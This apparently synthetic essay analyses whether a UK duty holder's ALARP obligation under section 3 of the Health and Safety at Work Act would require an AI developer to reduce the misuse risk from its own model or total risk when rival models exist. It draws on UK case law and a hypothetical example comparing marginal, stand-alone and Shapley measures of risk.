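# Own-undertaking risk or total societal risk: which quantity must an AI developer reduce?

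## The duty, the ALARP test and the question rivals raise

Health and safety law in Great Britain requires every employer to protect the public from the risks of its business, so far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers and regulators usually call this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Some researchers now propose applying ALARP to the most capable AI systems. This raises a problem that a mine owner does not have, because several companies offer AI products that can do much the same harm, and a person whom one company turns away can go to another.

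Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help someone with modest training make a biological weapon. Its engineers propose a filter that screens every conversation for requests about dangerous pathogens, with staff to review the accounts it flags. The filter is expensive to run and will sometimes block biologists who have honest reasons for asking. Shortly before the launch, a rival releases an equally capable model without a filter of this kind.

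The engineers can still argue that the filter will reduce the number of people who use the company's model to plan attacks. The finance director can reply that anyone the filter stops will open an account with the rival the same afternoon, so the company will have spent money and left the world about as dangerous as before. Both may have their facts right. The engineers are measuring the risk that comes through the company's own model, while the finance director is measuring total risk, the expected harm from all sources combined.

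### Section 3(1) and the burden of proof

Section 3(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 protects people who do not work for an employer but may be affected by its business, which the Act calls its "undertaking". The employer must run the undertaking so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose those people to risks to their health or safety. The person or company that owes this duty is called the duty holder.

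The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the national regulator for workplace safety. Its *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* (HSWA is the Act) lists three conditions for the duty to apply: there must be an employer or a self-employed person, there must be a risk to somebody other than that person or their employees, and the risk must arise from the conduct of the undertaking. An AI company with staff meets the first condition, and a model that could help to start an epidemic meets the second.

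The third condition is harder. HSE says the limits of an undertaking depend on the facts of each case, and gives weight to whether the duty holder controls the conditions and place of work. A developer controls its training runs and servers, but not the laboratory where a customer acts on the model's answers. The text of section 3 does not settle whether a stranger's crime can be a risk from the developer's undertaking. That depends on how the courts have read the word "risk".

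An employer that breaches the duty commits a crime. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, stress that the Act backs its main duties with criminal rather than civil sanctions. Unusually for a criminal case, section 40 requires a defendant who relies on the words "reasonably practicable" to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

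Within months, a member of Parliament, Mr Skeet, objected to this and asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution, according to Hansard for 18 February 1975. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, arguing that defendants in such cases would already have considered what means of protection were practicable as part of their statutory duty. The argument came back in the courts, and the Court of Appeal dealt with it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in December 2002. The law firm CMS writes in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* that the decision appears to have settled a conflict between lower courts.

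### What "reasonably practicable" means

The test comes from a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it, and it had a slippery flaw where a tree had fossilised. His widow sued the National Coal Board. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 note on the case, the Coal Mines Act 1911 placed an absolute duty on mine owners to secure the roof and sides of underground roads that people travelled along. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

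In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held in the Court of Appeal that those words meant something narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner was excused only on showing a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have.

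Relying on *Edwards* alone calls for some caution, because the case was a widow's civil claim under an older statute, while the Act of 1974 creates crimes. HSE's principles for inspectors, which date from 2001, quote both judges. HSE calls *Edwards* the key case but concedes that the courts have given little guidance on the point. By June 2025 it had announced a review of its ALARP guidelines, though it does not intend to change the principles of its wider framework on which risks are tolerable.

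Section 3 of the Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", not "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE considers that the two phrases call for the same tests. ALARP is the day-to-day term in the nuclear industry, according to the government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* of November 2025. A risk is ALARP when any further measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.

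This rule is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A measure that costs £3 million and prevents £1 million of harm would fail an ordinary analysis, but ALARP requires it unless a cost of three times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. The multiple that the cost may reach before the law excuses the measure is called the disproportion factor, and nobody has fixed its value. HSE believes that it should rise with the level of risk, and admits that no authoritative case has decided the question. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives only extreme examples: £1 million is plainly too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees, but plainly not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

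HSE also specifies what counts as a cost and what counts as a benefit. Costs include the expense of installing, running and maintaining the measure, and any productivity the business loses as a direct result. They exclude whether the company can afford the measure, because HSE wants to treat duty holders equally. A start-up with little cash therefore faces the same test as a company worth a trillion dollars. The benefit is the reduction in risk, and HSE wants the judgment to reflect what it calls "societal risk". HSE uses this term for the chance that a single accident kills many people at once, which it weighs more heavily than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. This is different from total risk, since even a single plant with no competitors can pose a large societal risk.

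HSE warns that a practice universal in an industry may still fall short of ALARP, so a developer cannot defend the lack of a filter merely by showing that nobody else has one. HSE also says that a high standard does not bind everybody just because a few employers have adopted it. A duty holder may relax its controls when circumstances change, provided that the risk remains ALARP, so the developer in the example may reconsider its filter after the rival's release. The guidance leaves open how to do the ALARP calculation.

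### Rival models and the two readings

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately does with a model's help, as with the weapon in the example. An accident is harm that neither the user nor the developer intended, such as an injury that follows from bad medical advice. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The finance director's argument is about misuse, because it depends on a person who wants to do harm and will look for another tool. The typical accident involves no such person.

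Many frontier developers publish voluntary safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will then apply. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that some of these frameworks let a company lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protection. The provisions rest on the finance director's argument that the change would not meaningfully increase total risk. GovAI doubts that this holds in general and argues that nobody should accept the approach as best practice without much more scrutiny.

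In an ALARP judgment, the filter's cost is the same on both readings, but its benefit differs. On the own-undertaking reading, the benefit is the reduction in risk through the developer's own model, so every attack the filter prevents through that model counts. On the total-risk reading, the benefit is the reduction in total risk after misusers have switched to rivals, so only attacks that then do not happen at all count. If nearly everyone switches, the benefit on the total-risk reading can be a small fraction of the benefit on the own-undertaking reading. The same filter may then be compulsory on the own-undertaking reading and grossly disproportionate on the total-risk reading.

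In *Edwards*, Asquith did not say which of the two risks he was weighing, and he had no reason to, because in a mine they rise and fall together. If the Coal Board had shored up that wall, no other wall would have fallen in its place, so the risk from the Board's undertaking and the total risk to Edwards would have dropped by the same amount.

HSE's wording leans towards the own-undertaking reading, since it describes a duty holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk. HSE's principles for inspectors confine the assessment to risks that the duty holder can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, through the conduct of its undertaking. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular that HSE has since withdrawn, said more directly that the risk to address was the one from the duty holder's own work activities. A rival's model is not part of the developer's undertaking.

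Some HSE guidance could also support the total-risk reading. HSE tells inspectors to measure a risk reduction from the present situation, which includes the rival's model. It also has a rule about measures that move a risk instead of removing it. If an employer installs a fan that clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them into the street, the added risk to passers-by counts against the benefit to the workers, since the hazard is the same. A supporter of the total-risk reading could say that the filter similarly moves a risk by sending the would-be attacker to a rival. The analogy is imperfect because the employer's own fan carries the fumes outside, whereas the attacker chooses to go to the rival and the rival chooses to serve him. Still, the rule shows that HSE is willing to subtract harm that occurs elsewhere.

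Even if a court accepted the total-risk reading, section 40 would require the developer to prove the facts its excuse depended on. That would mean showing that the rival's model was as capable and as poorly protected as the developer claimed, and that misusers would move to it. GovAI considers it very difficult in practice to evaluate a competitor's model or to be confident that its safeguards are weaker.

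### A question of law and of safety judgment

No court appears to have applied section 3 to the release of an AI model. In its December 2025 account of its approach to AI, HSE treats the Act as applicable whatever the technology, but the work it describes centres on the use of AI in workplaces and on machinery and products for workplaces, and it does not mention releasing a model to the public. HSE calls the scope of section 3 very broad and has a policy to guide enforcing authorities' discretion, so a release could fall within the section and still never lead to a prosecution. The Act also concerns work activities in Great Britain, so it may not cover much of the work of several of the largest developers, who do most of it in the United States.

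Private law offers a little more guidance, though on a different question. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. 4 Pump Court, a barristers' chambers, noted on the day of publication that few cases on the subject had reached the courts. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it built a model without suitable safeguards and knew what misuse could do. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare, and compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a maker of knives. A&O Shearman suspects that this comparison understates how serious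 and widespread the misuse of a model could be.

None of this applies directly to section 3. A claimant in negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, and English judges are reluctant to find one owed to an indeterminate class of people. Section 3 imposes a statutory duty towards anyone outside the workforce whom the undertaking may affect. A developer that would probably defeat a negligence claim could still have a case to answer under the Act.

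So part of the question is legal and unsettled. The rest would remain even if the Act never applied to any AI company, because people also want to use ALARP outside the courtroom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests it for frontier AI safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper starts from a problem with ordinary risk assessment, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, the severity looks infinite, so even a negligible probability seems to make the risk unacceptable. The paper argues that ALARP eases this problem.

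It does so only in part. ALARP shifts attention from the size of the risk to what one more measure would achieve and what it would cost, which is an easier question. But someone still has to put a finite value on what the measure achieves, or every measure would be justified at any cost. To value what the filter achieves, they must first decide whether to count the reduction in attacks through this developer's model or the reduction in attacks overall.

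## What counts as a risk from one's own undertaking in UK case law

A court must decide whether the developer's business exposed anyone to a risk before it can weigh the cost of a filter against its benefit. In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal said the prosecution must prove that there is a material risk, that it threatens people outside the workforce whom the undertaking may affect, and that it is "materially related" to the undertaking. The burden of proof passes to the defendant only after the prosecution has proved all three. The same court had warned in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002) that proving such matters "is not a formality".

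A developer could cite a rival's model at either of two stages. It could argue that a danger the public already faces from elsewhere is not a risk from its own undertaking, so the duty does not apply. Or it could accept the duty and argue that the filter would achieve too little to justify its cost. The reported cases are mostly about the first stage.

### Danger without injury

When inspectors checked two cooling towers at the Science Museum, they found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a serious lung infection. Nobody had caught it, and the museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Lord Justice Steyn held that the ordinary meaning of "risk" includes a possibility of danger, so the offence did not require anyone to have been harmed. He added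 that the trustees' narrower reading would make section 3(1) harder to enforce and seriously weaken a central part of the Act.

The people at risk may also have no connection to the business. Legionella from a capped-off length of pipe in a cooling tower at Faltec, a car-parts factory in a built-up area, infected four employees and one local resident, according to 2 Hare Court (2019), a barristers' chambers. The outbreak led to one offence under section 2, which protects employees, and another under section 3.

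If courts treated a model like a cooling tower, a developer could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody had yet used the model to help build a weapon. A real possibility that somebody would do so could be enough to count as a risk.

### Everyday risks and material risks

In *Regina v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal limited which possible dangers count as risks from an undertaking. A boy of three had jumped from some steps in a private school's playground, injured his head, and died after catching MRSA in hospital. The court quashed the headmaster's conviction. Estates Gazette reported that it mattered that nobody could fault the construction of the steps and that there had been no earlier accident, although the site had many steps from which a child might have jumped. The court regarded the chance that an unsupervised child would fall down steps as an ordinary incidence of everyday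 life, as Personnel Today put it. This was a reason to find that the way the headmaster ran the school had not exposed the boy to a real risk, rather than a special defence.

Later that year the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided *R v Chargot*. Shaun Riley, an employee, had died in January 2003 while driving a dumper truck. The Lords had to decide whether the prosecution must identify specific acts or omissions that amounted to a breach (Horlock and Snarr, *Proving it in reverse*). That would have been difficult because nobody saw the accident and its mechanism remained unknown (McManus and Balysz, 2011, *Sweet tangerine*). According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, the Lords held that the prosecution need only prove exposure to a risk, and that the accident itself can be evidence of one. But Lord Hope read "risk" to mean a material risk, which excludes the "trivial or fanciful".

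A prosecutor who followed *Chargot* would not have to name the safeguard that a developer left out, but would have to convince a jury that the danger was real. The developer could answer that the model's responses on pathogens contained nothing beyond a standard textbook.

### Work that contractors do

In June 1990 Associated Octel shut down its chemical plant at Ellesmere Port for annual maintenance and brought in a specialist firm to repair the lining of a tank. One of the firm's employees, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone, which he kept in an old paint bucket. His light bulb broke, and the vapour caught fire and badly burned him. Octel argued that it had no right to control how an independent contractor worked, so the injury did not come from the way Octel ran its undertaking.

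The Court of Appeal rejected this in 1994. In *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd*, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith held that an employer is prima facie liable if such an operation puts the contractor's workers or members of the public at risk, subject to the defence of reasonable practicability. The House of Lords upheld the conviction two years later. According to The Independent's *Employer guilty over injury to contractor* (1996), Lord Hoffmann said that Octel had confused vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for somebody else's wrong, with a duty that section 3 places on the employer itself. The question was simply whether the activity formed part of the undertaking. Octel's undertaking was running a chemical plant, which included having a tank repaired.

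In *Octel*, Lord Hoffmann said that whether an activity is part of an employer's undertaking is a question of fact for the jury in each case. Control, a factor in HSE's guidance, is still useful evidence, but an employer can be liable even if it had no right to direct the person who caused the harm.

In *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd* the Lords also cited an older case about a failure to inform, *R v Swan Hunter Shipbuilders* (1982). The shipbuilder had not warned a contractor's workmen of the fire danger in an oxygen-enriched atmosphere. One of them accidentally started a fire that killed eight people, and the courts convicted the shipbuilder for failing to give that warning.

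### Risks that reach people through somebody else's act

Two men were clearing litter beside the A228 for the waste company Veolia. Mr Griffiths, an agency worker, walked along the verge, while Mr Seymour, an employee, drove slowly behind him in a van. Seymour steered partly into the nearside lane of the dual carriageway to get round a post, and a lorry hit the van from behind. The impact threw the van forward, killing Griffiths and injuring Seymour.

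Veolia argued that the risk derived from a stranger's negligent driving, over which it had no control. The Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal, along with Tangerine Confectionery's, in August 2011. According to The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine*, Lord Justice Hughes reasoned that sections 2 and 3 cover risks materially related to the defendant's activities, and that the danger to men working beside fast traffic was plainly such a risk. He accepted that courts will sometimes need to look at the source of a risk, but thought a separate test of "derivation" would confuse more than it helped.

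In Tangerine's case, a worker was clearing a blockage from a sweet-making machine when it restarted, trapping and asphyxiating him. The company said that he had inexplicably ignored an instruction to isolate the machine, and that it could not have foreseen this. Hughes replied that the Act concerns "the possibility of injury", not how likely the actual events were. The company had to foresee that its machine could trap somebody, but not the specific mistake that led to this death.

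Hughes also held that the prosecution does not have to prove that the offence caused the injury. The judge considers causation when passing sentence. In *Controlled risks*, Veal describes this as a distinction between the cause of the risk, which the two sections address, and the cause of the accident. Veal acted for the prosecution, but McManus and Balysz read the judgment in much the same way. They see a slight softening in favour of defendants, because the court accepted that foreseeability helps to decide whether a risk exists, but they doubt this will change the result in most cases.

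By contrast, the High Court ruled for the swimmers in *Hampstead Heath Winter Swimming Club and Another v Corporation of London* (2005). In July 2004 the Corporation had refused to let the club use the Mixed Pond on Hampstead Heath early in the morning without lifeguards. The Birmingham Post reported that the Corporation was worried about safety and a possible prosecution by HSE. Mr Justice Stanley Burnton held that adults who know the risks of unsupervised swimming are free to take them. Those risks would come from the swimmers' own choice, not the Corporation's permission, so letting them swim would not expose them to a risk from its undertaking.

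This reasoning gives little support to a developer who says that it only gives people access to a model and that what they do with it is their own decision. The judge was protecting the liberty of informed adults, and each swimmer risked only himself or herself. But somebody who uses a model to plan an attack chooses a risk for other people, who have not agreed to it and may never have heard of the model.

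Another part of his reasoning could help a developer more. The House of Lords had recently cleared a council of civil liability to a Mr Tomlinson, who was injured in a lake it managed. Stanley Burnton thought it would be anomalous if the council had nevertheless committed a crime by failing to stop him swimming. A few weeks later, in *HSE v Kent County Council and Sevenoaks District Council*, a judge at Maidstone Crown Court reasoned similarly about a diseased tree that fell on a lorry and killed a passenger. He held that a conviction under section 3 would be anomalous if a highway authority owed no duty in tort, the part of civil law that covers negligence.

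The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects that developers will rarely be liable in civil law for misuse, so a developer could argue that section 3 should not reach further than negligence does. *Octel* offers a good reply, because Lord Hoffmann firmly distinguished the statutory duty from liability for other people's torts. The two 2005 decisions also came from a single High Court judge and a Crown Court judge, whose rulings carry less weight than those of the House of Lords. Still, no higher court appears to have decided how far section 3 extends past negligence when the immediate danger comes from a stranger's free choice.

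### Duties that several parties hold at once

In October 2005, Chad Mole's father took him and his younger brother to Splashlands, an indoor pool in Porthcawl run by Upper Bay Limited. Chad was seven and could not swim. His father did not give him armbands, and lost sight of him while playing with the younger boy. Another bather found Chad underwater near a jacuzzi at the deep end. He survived with severe brain damage.

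The company's assessment had identified that area as hard for staff to see. According to the evidence at trial, nobody was in the lifeguard's high chair at the deep end. A lifeguard had seen Chad by the jacuzzi, told him to go back to his parents and walked away. The company's rules instead required staff to ask an unsupervised child to stand at the poolside while they found the adult responsible.

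When the company sought permission to appeal, its counsel argued that none of its staff, arrangements or facilities had "added to the risks of drowning" to which the father had exposed Chad. This resembles the finance director's argument because it compares the company's conduct with a danger that somebody else had already created. In the Court of Appeal's *Upper Bay Ltd, R v* (2010), the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Judge, accepted that the father's failings had contributed to the accident, but said that they "did not begin to constitute a defence". The father and the company owed Chad different duties at the same time, and the company could not delegate its own. *Regina v Upper Bay Ltd* records that the court refused permission to appeal.

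The pool's operator was entitled to expect parents to supervise young children, but it had to anticipate that children sometimes slip away. Its written policies showed that it had foreseen this. By the same logic, a developer's published framework on misuse could become evidence that it foresaw misuse. The trial judge thought, however, that a company would be blameless if a parent's breach were the sole cause of an accident, and that the father's negligence was relevant to what the operator could reasonably have done.

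A more recent example is *LFH Moonfleet Manor Limited v R* (2025). Moonfleet Manor, a hotel in Weymouth, had its roof replaced in 2019, with Quadra as principal designer and Rocare as principal contractor. A slate weighing about 1.5 kilograms fell two storeys and fractured the skull of a three-year-old girl walking back from the swimming pool. Rocare pleaded guilty to its own offence, and a jury convicted Quadra and the hotel. The hotel's offence was to keep letting guests walk beside the scaffolding after repeated warnings. The jury acquitted it of failing to make suitable arrangements for managing the building project. The hotel appealed only against its sentence, and the Court of Appeal upheld its fine of £200,000, the largest of the three.

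The Luton Airport case comes closest to an argument about rivals. After the attack on Glasgow Airport in June 2007, British airports had to keep public vehicles 30 metres from their terminals where practically possible. C-T Aviation, a small design company, redesigned the area in front of the Luton terminal to comply. Security bollards moved the passenger drop-off point further away, so people who could previously walk straight to the terminal had to cross an access road. In May 2009, a lorry moving off from the new crossing killed Mary Whiting, aged 79.

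The crossing was 2 metres wide, although the design specified 2.5 metres and the regulations for public zebra crossings required at least 2.4. It had no give-way lines to hold lorries back. The gap in the guard rails was 1.9 metres wider than the crossing, so a pedestrian could step into the road beside the crossing, where a waiting driver might not see her. A jury acquitted the lorry driver of causing death by careless driving. Juries convicted the airport operator and C-T Aviation under section 3.

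C-T Aviation appealed on the single ground that there was not enough evidence of a material risk. It argued that pedestrians everywhere sometimes collide with vehicles, that society tolerates this, and that the crossing was much like many others. The Court of Appeal answered that the jury had to consider this crossing, with the features the company had given it or left out. *Porter* had not changed the statutory test, and its facts were very different. The prosecution argued that treating similar risks outside an employer's undertaking as a complete answer would "impermissibly rewrite the statutory test", and that comparison with places where standards were lower could start a "race to the bottom". The judges saw "considerable force" in this argument.

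They added this remark after giving their main reasons, so courts are not bound to follow it. They also rejected comparison only as a *complete* answer. Even so, the remark weakens the position of a developer who hopes to avoid the duty simply by showing that a rival's model is just as dangerous.

### Whether section 3 could reach a model release

There is no ruling on an AI model, so any answer must be inferred from these cases. The first step, showing that releasing a model is part of the company's undertaking, seems easy under Lord Hoffmann's test. An AI company's business is to build models and let people use them, and releasing a model is at least as central to that business as repairing a tank was to Octel's.

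How the company releases the model could matter. If it runs the model on its own servers, it generates every answer itself, can watch for misuse and can close accounts, so its conduct continues for as long as the service does. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anybody can copy them and run the model elsewhere. The company could then argue that a stranger's later use is not part of its undertaking. A prosecutor would answer that publishing the weights was itself part of the undertaking, and that under the *Science Museum* decision the offence does not require the danger to have hurt anybody.

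*C-T Aviation* gives the prosecutor some help here. The defendant was convicted even though its product was largely information, in the form of drawings. Construction had finished by March 2009, two months before the death, and a different company operated the airport. But both sides had accepted that designing the road layout and supervising its construction were part of C-T Aviation's undertaking, so the court did not have to decide the point. Publishing weights also differs from that work because the developer does not supervise what downloaders do with them.

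The misuser's intention is a harder problem, because Veolia's lorry driver, Chad's father and Tangerine's employee were at worst careless. A developer would argue that a planned attack is different and that the attacker alone is responsible for it. In many areas of law this would be an argument about causation, but *Tangerine* makes it weaker under section 3 because the prosecution does not have to prove that the developer caused the injury. The prosecution must still link the risk to the undertaking. That link would be stronger if the model supplied something the attacker needed and could not easily find elsewhere, and if the developer's own tests had shown this before the release.

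Under current case law, a misuser's choice probably does not by itself take the risk outside the undertaking. This is far from certain, because the courts would be extending a rule about carelessness to deliberate crime, under a statute that itself imposes criminal liability. Steyn's approach in the *Science Museum* case would support this extension because it favours the reading that protects the public. Stanley Burnton relied instead on the presumption that Parliament intends to make just and fair law, as would a company facing conviction for a stranger's plot.

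The Act's age also causes practical problems. At Luton, experts could measure the crossing and compare it with regulations that set a minimum width, but they still disagreed on various points. A jury trying a developer would have no statutory figure for how often a model may answer a dangerous question, and would need evidence about what an amateur could achieve with the answers. Because the same model can respond differently to small changes in wording, the two sides could test it honestly and report different results.

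It is also unclear how the duty applies across borders. In the cases about museums, roads, pools and airports, the business, the danger and the people at risk were all in Great Britain. Suppose a company in California trains a model there, runs it on American servers and sells access to a customer in Leeds. A prosecutor could argue that serving British customers is conduct in Britain, and the company could reply that it made every decision about safeguards in California. If the developer is in London and the victims are abroad, the undertaking is clearly British, but it is unclear whether an Act about work in Great Britain protects people in other countries. Section 3(1) refers only to persons "who may be affected", without specifying where they must be.

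### Harm that would have happened anyway

The courts in these cases did not compare the defendant's risk with the harm that others would have caused if the defendant had behaved better. The argument in *Upper Bay* that the pool had added nothing to the father's risk was not such a comparison, because nobody claimed that Chad would have nearly drowned somewhere else if the lifeguards had done their job.

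Chad's father and the lifeguards could each have prevented the accident, which happened because all of them failed. At Moonfleet Manor, the girl would have been protected if either the builders had covered the path or the hotel had moved it. In both cases, one party's carelessness made the other's care more valuable. With two competing AI developers, however, the harm can happen if only one of them fails, so on the total-risk reading a rival's carelessness makes the developer's filter less valuable. The rule that duties run concurrently therefore establishes that the developer has its own duty, but not how much credit it should get for its filter.

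The comparison with other crossings in *C-T Aviation* does not settle this either, because a better crossing at Luton would not have sent Mrs Whiting to a worse one elsewhere. In *Porter* the child could have jumped from other steps, but the court treated the number of those steps and the lack of accidents on them as evidence that the danger was slight. It did not say that fencing off one flight would have been pointless because he would have found another.

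A developer that fails at the first stage could still point to its rival's model at the second, where it has to prove that a filter was not reasonably practicable. Hughes said in *Tangerine* that this depends on all the circumstances, chiefly the foreseeable risk of injury, how grave the injury would be and what the suggested precaution would involve. In *Austin Rover* (1990) the House of Lords had also named the foreseeable risk and the cost of preventive measures as the relevant factors. Neither test specifies whether the risk is the one arising through the defendant's own activity or the one that would remain after people had turned to somebody else. "All the circumstances" is broad enough to include evidence about a rival, but the weight of that evidence would depend on how the court measures the developer's part in a danger that several companies share.

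## Five ways to measure one developer's part in a shared risk

The engineers and the finance director disagreed over two quantities, risk through the model and total risk. A developer could also measure at least three others, and the results can differ widely.

Suppose 100 people a year each make one attempt at a serious attack. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time if the attacker has a capable model without safeguards, and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Two companies, A and B, offer such models. Twenty of the attackers can use only A's model, perhaps because of where they live or which software they know. Another 20 can use only B's. The remaining 60 can use either, and split evenly when both are available. Suppose also that releasing a new model does not lead more people to try. These numbers are hypothetical.

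Write R(S) for total risk when the set S of models is available, measured here in expected successful attacks a year. Three cases are enough for the whole example:

- With no model, R(∅) = 100 × 0.001 = 0.10.
- With A alone, 80 attackers have a model and 20 do not, so R({A}) = 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.82. R({B}) is also 0.82.
- With both, everybody has a model, so R({A, B}) = 100 × 0.01 = 1.00.

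### The five quantities

Let N stand for all the models available at the time. **Total risk** is then simply:

R(N)

It rises from 0.82 to 1.00 when B joins A, because the 20 people who could not use A now have a model too. It does not measure how much of the harm is due to any one developer.

**Stand-alone risk** is the harm A would add if no rival model existed:

R({A}) − R(∅)

This is 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72. B does not appear in the formula, so its release cannot change the result. Many laboratory tests are designed to measure something close to this quantity. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of whether a model helps people with weapons or hacking typically compare its answers with internet search results.

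**Risk through the model** is the added harm that occurs by way of A, given the rivals that exist. If u is the number of attempts people make with A when all the models in N are available, p the chance of success with A and p₀ the chance with no model, the formula is:

u × (p − p₀)

Each attacker who uses A gains 0.9 percentage points. Before B arrives, 80 people use A, so the risk through A is 80 × 0.009 = 0.72. After B arrives, 30 of the 60 flexible attackers switch to it, leaving A with 50 users and a risk of 0.45. Calculating this requires both R and information about who uses which model.

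**Marginal risk** is the rise in total risk when A joins the models that rivals already offer:

R(N) − R(N without A)

While A is the only model, this equals its stand-alone risk, 0.72. Once B exists, it falls to 1.00 − 0.82 = 0.18, because only the 20 attackers who cannot use B still depend on A.

The **Shapley share** takes its name from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the players in a random order, with every order equally likely, and gave each player the amount that he or she could expect to add to those who came before. For models, with P as the set that arrived before A, the share is:

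the average, over every possible order of arrival, of R(P and A together) − R(P)

Two models can arrive in only two orders. A adds 0.72 attacks if it comes first and 0.18 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. B's share is the same. Together the shares make 0.90, which is what the two models add to the 0.10 attacks that would happen anyway. Shapley's method always divides up the whole amount.

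The table also gives a variant in which the models are perfect substitutes, meaning that all 100 attackers can use either.

| Expected attacks a year | A alone, 60 flexible | A and B, 60 flexible | A alone, all 100 flexible | A and B, all 100 flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A's stand-alone risk | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Risk through A | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
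| A's marginal risk | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A's Shapley share | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Risk through A matches A's Shapley share in every column, but only because the flexible attackers split evenly. If all 60 had stayed with A out of habit after B's release, the risk through A would still be 0.72 and the risk through B only 0.18, while each model's Shapley share would remain 0.45. A's marginal risk would also have dropped to 0.18, even though A had lost no users, because the 60 could now switch to B if A disappeared.

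### Why marginal risks need not add up to the total

With 60 flexible attackers, the two marginal risks sum to 0.36, but the models together add 0.90. The flexible attackers account for the missing 0.54. If either model were withdrawn, they would use the other, so each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not stop them. Yet with neither model, they would manage 0.06 attacks a year instead of 0.60. The stand-alone risks sum to 1.44, which is too high because it counts the same 60 people twice.

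In the extreme case, where the models are perfect substitutes, each company's marginal risk is zero. A regulator who added up the companies' marginal risks would conclude that AI posed no risk of this attack, even though the models had made it ten times as likely.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide deaths among causes. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of five people who died after some combination of hepatitis C, smoking and alcohol. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented 60% of the deaths, and so would removing smoking. Removing both would have prevented 80% rather than 120%, because removing either one alone would have saved some of the same people.

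One solution is to remove the causes one at a time and credit each with the deaths its removal prevents at that point. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out that these credits add up to the joint effect whatever the order. The credit for a single cause depends on the order, so they also average over the possible orders, which is Shapley's idea applied to disease. They used data from a study of stroke patients in 32 countries, with ten risk factors such as smoking, diet and high blood pressure. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and they suggest averaging over at least 1,000 orders picked at random.

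The same thing happens with models if each developer measures its marginal risk on the day of release. A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.18, which add up to 0.90. But the models are equally dangerous, and B's figure is a quarter of A's only because B released its model later.

Ferguson and colleagues raise another problem that applies to AI: removing one cause can change the others. For example, a better diet also lowers blood pressure, which changes the benefit of treating blood pressure afterwards. Marginal risk as defined here assumes that B would be on the market with or without A. That may be wrong if B's developer released its model in response to A. In that case, neither model would have been released without A, so releasing A would have raised total risk by 0.90, five times A's marginal risk.

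### Harms with more causes than they need

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when there were more causes than were needed to produce it, so that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. Tomlin (2022) imagines a version of Julius Caesar's murder in which five men stab him at the same moment. Together they kill him, but Caesar would still have died if any one of them had stayed at home.

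Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives an example about AI. Many people could have copied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and released the copy, but the first release would have done all the damage. If ten people do this and the damage is 10 million units, each person's marginal harm is zero, because the other nine would have done it anyway. Shapley values split the damage equally, so each person's share is 1 million units.

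Stand-alone risk can miss such harms too. GovAI describes a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's marginal contribution is zero because the other four would have been enough. If exposure at one mine alone would have been harmless, each mine's stand-alone contribution is also zero. The worker still gets cancer, and by symmetry each mine's Shapley share is a fifth of the harm.

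A zero of this kind does not show that a developer did nothing wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004), Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms.

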